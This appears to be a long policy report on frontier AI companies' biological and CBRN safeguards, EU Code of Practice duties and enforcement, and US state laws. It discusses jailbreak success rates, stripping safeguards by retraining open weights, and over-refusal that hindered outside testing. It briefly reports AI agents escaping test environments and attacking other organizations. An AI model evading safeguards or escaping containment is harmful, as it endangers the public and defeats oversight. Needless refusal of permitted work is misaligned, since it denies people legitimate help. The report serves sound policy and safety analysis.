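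Google then adopted much the same safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI already had. It added measures to block dangerous answers, limited how fast people could use the model, and set up automated monitoring that passes suspicious conversations to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists. The reviewers can have accounts disabled. Before launch, an internal council approved a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards dealt with the risks. Google did not report how often the safeguards missed dangerous requests or blocked legitimate biology questions.

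Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that further analysis had shown Deep Think to be below the critical level after all. By November, Google had also redefined that level as uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model, improved on several laboratory benchmarks but did not reach even the alert threshold under the new framework.

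To see why the wording matters, suppose a model doubles an amateur's chance of carrying out an attack, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The model has arguably caused a substantial increase in ability, but it adds only one expected death per attempt. Whether the total expected harm counts as severe depends on how many people Google thinks would try. The new definition is closer to what matters, but it relies more on estimates that Google calls highly uncertain.

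Google had stronger evidence for its lower assessment than the change in wording. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users but gave people with less training little help and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results from a randomized laboratory trial of novices, although that trial used older models. In November 2025, it kept the CBRN safeguards as a precaution even though its own framework no longer registered an alert.

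Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, adds a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. For models at the critical CBRN level, it also recommends protecting the weights at Security Level "2+" on a scale devised by RAND, a research organization. This adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to the Level 2 security that Google required in August 2025. Anthropic had loosened its own requirements for protection against insiders in May 2025.

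The same framework allows Google to do less to reduce risk in some cases. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider how capable other public models are and how well their developers protect them. Unlike OpenAI's similar clause, Google's does not require the company to acknowledge publicly when it relies on it. Google may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

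### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. It published a risk management framework and the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) about six weeks later, on August 20. The card identifies biology as the "area of highest concern". With its safeguards off, Grok 4 scored 60 percent on a virology troubleshooting test through the API and 71 percent in the web version, compared with 22.1 percent for human experts. It also beat experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Under the standards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google applied that summer, a model with results like these needed protections on the day of release.

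The card describes "narrow, topically-focused filters" against biological and chemical weapons requests in all of xAI's products. The filters block detailed help with the steps that xAI considers critical to making a weapon. xAI also instructs the model, in hidden text before every conversation, to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause serious harm. The company did not test for radiological or nuclear risks, because governments restrict both the information and the materials. xAI published nothing about safeguards at launch, so outsiders could not tell whether the filters had been running since July.

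xAI's August framework aimed for a model that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This threshold was unusual because it limits what the model does with its safeguards on, whereas the other companies' thresholds concern what a model could do without them. OpenAI had abandoned a similar approach in April because of the risk of jailbreaks. xAI tested jailbreaks and reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1 percent of harmful requests. But those requests covered crime in general, and the company gave no separate figure for biology.

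xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, follows the same pattern of high scores and a short account of the safeguards.

| Test (percent correct) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 87 | 91 | 61 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55 | 54 | 22 |
| Laboratory protocol troubleshooting | 76 | 79 | 79 |
| Figures from biology papers | 29 | 66 | 77 |
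| Genetic cloning problems | 45 | 67 | 60 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 83 | 90 | 43 |

The card's text puts Grok 4.20 below the human baseline on cloning problems, but its results put the model above that baseline. This is probably a drafting error, but it appears in the assessment that is supposed to determine how much protection the model needs.

xAI called its chemical and biological input filters "initial mitigations", eight months after it had first described such filters. It reported that they refuse almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge and gave no rate. Direct requests are the easiest to catch, and an attacker who knows about the filter has every reason to ask indirectly. The company gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test, with a focus on catastrophic risk, but did not publish what they found. It listed real-time safety monitoring among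 the measures it was still exploring.

On a general test of harmful tasks for AI agents, such as fraud and cybercrime, Grok 4.20 complied 30 percent of the time, up from 14 percent for Grok 4 the previous August. The test does not measure biological safeguards, and xAI may have run it differently the second time. Still, the results show little sign that refusals became stronger as the model improved.

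### Meta

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. The timing is better explained by a promise companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish such policies by the Paris summit that February than by US policy. Meta set its thresholds by outcome. If a model would significantly help someone toward a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, Meta would rate it high risk and not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop development.

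In 2026 Meta replaced this with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control over AI systems to the risks covered. Its first report on a model under the new framework was the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026. Muse Spark is a closed model and was then available only through Meta's own products. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model high risk. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

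Meta considered two kinds of attacker: a small group with low or moderate skills seeking a low- or medium-impact weapon, and a well-resourced group of experts trying to match a known high-impact agent. It postponed a full assessment of help with novel pathogens until it deployed the model in other ways. Like Google, it only outlined its safeguards, which were refusals, measures to deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behavior over long periods.

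It did publish refusal rates on dangerous questions, alongside its competitors' rates.

| Questions refused (percent) | Meta AI with Muse Spark | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 98.0 | 95.4 | 75.4 | 59.2 |
| Chemical agents | 99.4 | 97.6 | 88.4 | 96.6 |

The comparison favors Meta because it tested its own finished product but tested the other models through developer interfaces, which leave out any extra protections in their consumer apps. Refusing more is also not always safer, since some questions about dangerous biology can be answered well without revealing anything harmful. The report has better evidence about Anthropic: Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its biological capability tests because the model refused too many of the questions. Its refusals still hindered a competitor's testing a year after the ASL-3 activation.

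In a general test of harmful requests, a persistent automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4, 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 81.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test was not specific to biology, but a weapons project would require the same persistence.

In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reached the same conclusion about chemical and biological risk and added cybersecurity. On August 10, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and Mark Zuckerberg published an essay defending open American models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported Zuckerberg's complaint that US "restrictions" benefit "foreign labs". Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* model card rates the chemical and biological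 risk as moderate or lower.

That rating is plausible for a model of this size. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 on a general capability index, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's closed flagship. However, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. The original Muse Spark met the acceptable level of risk only because of its safeguards. Meta left malicious retraining out of that assessment because it assumed users would not have access to the weights, so an open release of a stronger model would need a different safety argument.

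### Open-weight models

OpenAI had already tried to make such an argument. On August 5, 2025, thirteen days after the White House encouraged open releases in the Action Plan, it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an expert attacker could make the larger one. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, to improve it at work related to creating biological threats. They also let it browse the web.

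Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High capability. It was slightly better at biology than some existing open-weight models but did not advance the field substantially. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High, and the company released it. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biological material from the training data, which is one of the few protections that remain after someone downloads a model.

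This was a demanding test, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and computing power. Its weak point is the comparison with o3. Two days later, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, although GPT-5 did about as well as o3 on biology. If o3 was close to the High threshold, a model somewhat below o3 may not have been very far from that threshold either. The developer of a closed model can add protections if its assessment was wrong, but OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss. Better training methods or laboratory software could also make the same weights more dangerous in a few years.

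The comparison with other open models can miss a gradual increase, a problem OpenAI had guarded against when it classified ChatGPT agent. Here the small increases come from different developers, so together they can cross a threshold without any one developer being held responsible.

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, reported in 2026 that her team had found capable open-weight models quite comparable to frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She added that information is only one small step toward an attack, since the attacker must still obtain materials and build, test and release the agent. RAND's finding therefore does not show that the models have made attacks likely.

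Some of Meta's results suggest that the gap between open and closed models was already small in dangerous areas. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-source models on the difficult steps of obtaining, making and using weapons.

| Area tested (score) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
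| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did slightly better than Muse Spark on tests about biological threats and equally well on tests about carrying out an attack. Meta considered Muse Spark too risky to release without safeguards, partly because of these tests. Anyone who has downloaded model A can probably get similar help without any filter or monitoring.

A more durable protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered material related to biological threats from the training data before training models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, over ten times better than earlier protections, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. The models were also small,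 so the method may work less well on a large model that can infer what the filter removed.

The leading Chinese developers release many of the strongest open models and publish little about biological risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) credited only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with substantive tests for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the two Chinese companies in the comparison, had published none. Research institutes have published more. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also develops models, published a risk framework that month with the safety organization Concordia AI. The laboratory tested Chinese and Western models and could not rule out that most of them had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risk. Google reached a similar conclusion about Deep Think two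 weeks later, but the laboratory had no power to make other developers respond to its findings.

Poor testing is common among open-weight developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed standards suited to models that anyone can modify and reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all of the standards, and most met none. The review may understate how much testing happens, because developers may keep their results private. Even so, for most open models, nobody outside the developer has a good basis for judging the biological risk before the weights are public.

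### How independent reviewers rank the companies

The AI Safety Index gives the broadest ranking. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, collects evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. In the July 2025 edition, which used 33 indicators in six areas, the results were:

| Company | Overall grade, July 2025 |
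|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |
| Zhipu AI | F |
| DeepSeek | F |

These grades include matters that have little to do with weapons, such as whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's separate comparison of dangerous-capability tests is more relevant. It shows what each company's published tests covered, how much detail the company gave about its methods, and whether it classified the result under its own framework. The July edition also gives page counts, including 122 pages for Anthropic's Claude 4 card, 36 of them on frontier risks. xAI's card for Grok 4 has seven pages before the references.

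This method rewards disclosure, which is all that most outsiders can see. A company with excellent filters would score badly if it kept them secret, and a company that publishes a long report may still have weak protections. The 2025 grades are also out of date for Meta, which has since published a report of more than 150 pages on Muse Spark.

Judged only by the published evidence on biology, Anthropic and OpenAI are still ahead, because they reported how often their safeguards fail and described successful attacks by outsiders. Google explained its threshold decisions better than Meta did but, unlike Meta, did not publish refusal rates. xAI's filters sound effective, but it has published almost no figures on them. Most open-weight developers come last because they have neither enforceable safeguards nor adequate tests.

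### Which explanations fit the differences

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all described stricter biological safeguards between May 22 and August 20, 2025. The federal deregulatory turn affected all four companies, so it cannot explain why their safeguards differ. It also did not lead any of them to drop those safeguards.

Rising capability explains most of the timing of the safeguards. The companies' models became good at virology within months of one another, and Meta, which had no comparable model in 2025, reported high risk once it had one. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's main open model that year, scores 14 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2. But capability does not explain the depth of the safeguards, since Grok 4 did about as well as GPT-5 on biology tests and xAI released it with far less public evidence of protection.

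If leaders' beliefs about AI risk were the main cause, the companies whose leaders fear AI most should have done the most. This fits Anthropic but fits xAI poorly, since Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity. He may worry more about AI systems escaping control than about amateurs with pathogens, or he may have put catching up with OpenAI first. Leaders' beliefs also do little to explain why Meta accepted a high-risk rating and built safeguards to match, since Zuckerberg has argued for openness and against restrictions.

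The strategy explanation has the opposite problem, because Meta has more to lose than most from rules that burden open models and so had little reason to provide evidence that a model like its own is dangerous without safeguards. A milder version works better. Once three large competitors had published biological safeguards, a company without any would have stood out to regulators, customers and journalists, so copying them was safer. This motive is hard to distinguish from concern about reputation, and both would lead to visible, fairly cheap safeguards, which describes xAI's filters well.

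Legal rules that took the place of federal policy explain some of the companies' safety documents. The European code names four main risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google signed the code and added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and its April 2026 card covers the same four risks. Meta refused to sign, and its framework leaves out manipulation as well as radiological and nuclear weapons. The rules may have set a minimum for what companies assess and publish, but they don't explain why Google kept safeguards after its alert had lapsed or why Anthropic paid outsiders to break its classifiers.

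The differences also follow how each company distributes its models. Companies that sell access to a closed model can add a filter and keep their customers, while those that give away weights have to choose between releasing and withholding them. Meta has distributed models both ways, so its promise to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 is a better test of its motives than another filter. To withhold them because of biological risk, Meta would have to break that public promise and give up part of its strategy while Washington was encouraging open releases.

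## The EU Code of Practice

In 2025 the European Union was preparing requirements for AI companies that went well beyond the federal reporting rule the United States had just withdrawn. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, binds any company that offers a model on the European market, including American companies. According to the substitution explanation, European rules replaced federal pressure. If so, the companies' safeguards should match the rules' requirements and timetable.

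### What the AI Act requires

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced ones. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that these developers must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from these duties.

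Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

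The biological model Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the computing power in the European threshold, though it was well above Biden's separate threshold for biological models. A model that handles only DNA also may not count as general-purpose. The European duties therefore cover chatbots that might coach a novice but probably not specialized biological design tools.

### How the Code turns the duties into steps

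The Act does not specify what counts as an adequate test or a sufficient reduction in risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a detailed way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

A signatory first writes a framework, much like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI already had. It describes how the company will assess risks, when it will run lighter tests during development, and what protections each tier of risk would require. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. It must finalize the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give an unredacted copy, within five business days of finalizing it, to the AI Office, the part of the European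 Commission that supervises these models.

Next, the signatory identifies the systemic risks of each model. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, lists four that every signatory must assess: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. The signatory develops scenarios for each risk, runs tests that are at least state of the art, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Samwald and colleagues include human uplift studies, such as Anthropic's planning trial, among their examples of suitable tests.

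The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For CBRN, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because testing may not reveal everything a model can do and users may get around its safeguards. This margin resembles Anthropic's rule that an ambiguous result counts against the model, although under the Code the company chooses the margin's size. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections, and assess it again.

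Under OpenAI's 2023 method, a model could pass by refusing the test questions. Assessing a model again after adding safeguards could repeat this flaw. To prevent this, Samwald and colleagues ask for a comparison with the risk the same model poses when testers have drawn out its full capabilities.

The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and malicious retraining. The Code's examples include filtering training data, monitoring questions and answers, training models to refuse requests, and restricting access to vetted users. Signatories may choose other safeguards, and the Code sets no limit on the share of dangerous requests that a filter may miss.

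To secure a model's weights, the company specifies which attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and outside criminals, and protects the model accordingly. This commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. As open-weight models improve, more closed models will qualify for the exemption, though the leading ones will not.

Finally, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report before release. In it, the signatory must justify its decision to proceed, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how its security measures achieve their purpose. It must also include all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of questions and answers from each test. OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 contain far less about how the weights are protected than a Model Report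 must. But the regulator receives the Model Report under confidentiality rules, so it does little to help outsiders check the company's claims.

A signatory's duties continue after it releases a model. It must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. It must also report serious incidents quickly. According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that would presumably include the theft of a model's weights.

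### How the CBRN category compares with the companies' thresholds

METR (2025) published an example framework for companies to adapt, organized around the same four risks. It describes the CBRN category as "risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". In a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Commission warned of "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons".

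Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold and OpenAI's High level both concern deliberate misuse by people with little training. The European category also includes accidents and help for experts as well as novices. It covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI had removed from its binding thresholds in April 2025.

However, the Code names the category of risk without specifying how much capability is too much. OpenAI's and Google's definitions cover only severe harm, and a signatory can use similar definitions as its tiers if it can justify them to the AI Office. Anthropic could submit CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with little change, and CBRN-4 would serve as the tier that Opus 4 has not yet reached.

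### The calendar and the signatories

Companies could read drafts of the Code months before it was final. The first draft came out in November 2024. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was public by January, and its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. The final text came out ten weeks after the planned date of May 2, which Jackson (2025) reports in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*. The last date in the table, for older models, comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

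| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Three drafts of the Code |
| July 10, 2025 | Publication of the final Code |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2, 2025 |

About 26 companies initially signed the code, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, but none of the leading Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, a decision it announced on July 31 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

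On July 18, Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still obey the Act, so it gave up only the convenience of an agreed route to compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

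Because signing brings those advantages, it is weak evidence of a company's motives. Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing much of what the safety chapter asks, so they gained legal certainty for modest extra work. Signing annoyed the White House, but they shared the blame with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also signed, and with Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

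The duties on general-purpose models became law a year before the Commission could fine companies for neglecting them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, found the AI Office "very cooperative" during that year. The EU later postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, but it started enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule.

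Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

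The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

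The pressure increased after companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered this threat new in connection with specific incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on November 6 about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response.

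Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The AI Office was still analyzing the answers to its first requests. By late November the Commission had not announced a fine or formal investigation of either company under the Act.

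Very little of this enforcement has concerned biological weapons. In October Virkkunen called them a more serious danger for the future and said present risks were mainly in cybersecurity. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also reports her suspicion that some companies' warnings about AI could be marketing. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code is more permissive and allows a company to release a dangerous model if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

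The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what it receives. When the Code came out, the experts behind the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Fifteen months later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recorded continuing criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

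### Whether European law caused the safeguards of 2025

The table compares the European dates with the main steps that the companies took.

| Step in 2025 | Publication of the Code | Start of the duties | Start of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 22 | 49 days before | 72 days before | 437 days before |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent as High, July 17 | 7 days after | 16 days before | 381 days before |
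| Google publishes the Deep Think card, August 1 | 22 days after | 1 day before | 366 days before |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5 as High, August 7 | 28 days after | 5 days after | 360 days before |
| xAI publishes its framework and Grok 4 card, August 20 | 41 days after | 18 days after | 347 days before |

Legal obligation cannot explain the first two steps. Because Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent came out before August 2, 2025, their developers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections on Opus 4 more than two years before that deadline. OpenAI was already running early versions of its monitors on o3 by June 18, before the Code appeared.

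The companies may have acted in anticipation of the Code. They had seen three drafts by March 2025 and had reason to expect the final version on May 2, twenty days before Anthropic released Opus 4. Any filter they built for a model released that spring or summer would also work for later models, as ChatGPT agent's monitor did for GPT-5, and the later models would have to comply at once. A manager who knew the duties were coming could sensibly have started early to allow more time to find faults.

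Anticipation of the EU rules may have partly motivated the ASL-3 protections, but it cannot explain their origin. Anthropic wrote down the ASL-3 commitments before the Act passed and planned its classifiers before the first draft of the Code appeared. The protections also covered only biological weapons at launch, a narrow scope for a company preparing to answer for all four CBRN fields.

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic made some policy changes that moved away from the coming rules. METR based an earlier version of its example framework mainly on the Code's third draft, and that version already lists all four CBRN fields. OpenAI removed two of those fields from its binding categories a month after the draft. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, although signatories of the final Code must describe, at least in outline, what protections each tier will need.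 It also narrowed its promises on insiders, a group that signatories must consider when setting their security goal. A company writing its policy mainly for European regulators would have had reason to avoid these changes.

Anthropic and OpenAI also did not rush to rewrite their frameworks after the Code appeared. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared the Code with the companies' then-current policies. Anthropic's dated from May and OpenAI's from April, while Google's dated from September and xAI's from August, after the Code was published. The Code therefore seems to have had more influence, at first, on companies that had published less about their safeguards. Criticism of xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card may also have prompted its update.

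European law influenced OpenAI's later documents more clearly. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. This explanation and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fit well with the idea that European law substituted for US rules, but both came after the company had built its main biological safeguards.

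### What the drafters took from the companies

The Code's close resemblance to the companies' frameworks would be poor evidence for substitution if the drafters borrowed from the companies. They could have done so, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks before the first draft. The experts who led the work acknowledge that they incorporated several rounds of feedback from developers, civil society and independent specialists. When Virkkunen invited companies to sign, she described the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

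She was trying to persuade companies to join, so she had reason to emphasize their part in it. The text is better evidence. Samwald and colleagues organize risk into tiers of model capability, the central idea of the 2023 frameworks. They ask for access to the "helpful-only" version of a model, the industry's term for one without refusal training, and cite the RAND work on weight security that Google also uses. The drafters may have taken some of this from the same outside researchers who had advised the companies. Even so, METR was able to combine the third draft with common elements of company policies in a single example framework, so the two were largely compatible by the spring of 2025.

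The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained no key performance indicators, which are numerical measures of whether a company is complying, and told readers not to expect any in the final version. It strengthened the reporting commitments instead. This suited companies with existing frameworks, because they could keep their own thresholds and error rates. The draft attributed its revisions to feedback from stakeholders in general, so the developers may not have been responsible for them.

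Companies can also influence the standard after signing. Samwald and colleagues expect that suitable measures will often have to be "at least the state of the art", and the best companies largely determine what that is. If Anthropic shows that a classifier can block most weapons questions with few false alarms, the AI Office can ask its competitors why their classifiers do worse. This would benefit a company that wanted to use regulation strategically, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic timed ASL-3 for this purpose.

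The companies and the drafters influenced each other. The companies supplied much of the Code's structure, and the drafters added duties that some companies had avoided. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework only after it had signed the Code, and the Code's protections for outside evaluators go beyond anything in the companies' 2025 frameworks.

### What the Code added

The Code probably matters more for keeping safeguards in place than for creating them. In early 2025 Anthropic could drop a promise from its policy with the approval of its own board. A signatory that removes a biological filter must now determine that the remaining risk is acceptable and be able to show the AI Office its reasons. It must also record how and why it changed its framework and send the office the new version. A company could abandon the Code, but it would still have to reduce systemic risks under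 the Act. These requirements make it harder to weaken safeguards quietly, provided that AI Office staff read the documents and object when safeguards are weakened.

A regulator that receives every relevant test result can also compare companies in ways the public cannot. The AI Office can, for example, ask xAI and Google for the biological failure rates missing from their model cards. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, as the experts behind the safety chapter had recommended, so that employees can report a false or incomplete account. OpenAI found European compliance useful enough to ask California to accept it.

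European law also applies to companies that had done little voluntarily. The Act binds Meta even though it has not signed the Code, and several Chinese developers received the Commission's requests. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which had published no dangerous-capability tests by mid-2025, must test any of their models that carry systemic risk and are available in Europe.

The Commission has much less power over open weights once they are public. It can fine developers and order them to stop offering a model in the EU, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. For these models, the assessment before release is therefore the only one that can prevent misuse.

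## State laws, liability and federal preemption

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI that names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU requires developers to reduce the risks of their most advanced models, whereas the state laws mostly require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. Whether a company breaks state law by weakening its biological safeguards may therefore depend on what it had already committed to in that policy.

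### Three similar statutes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

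California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Biden's order used the same general threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California did not adopt the order's much lower threshold for biological models, so SB 53, like the European duties, covers chatbots but not most biological design tools.

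SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that evades control, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon. "Expert-level" describes the help rather than the person receiving it, so the definition covers assistance to both novices and trained chemists. The casualty threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A chemical attack that seriously injured 200 people would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

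The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that its model adds nothing. Anthropic had adopted the same rule in 2023.

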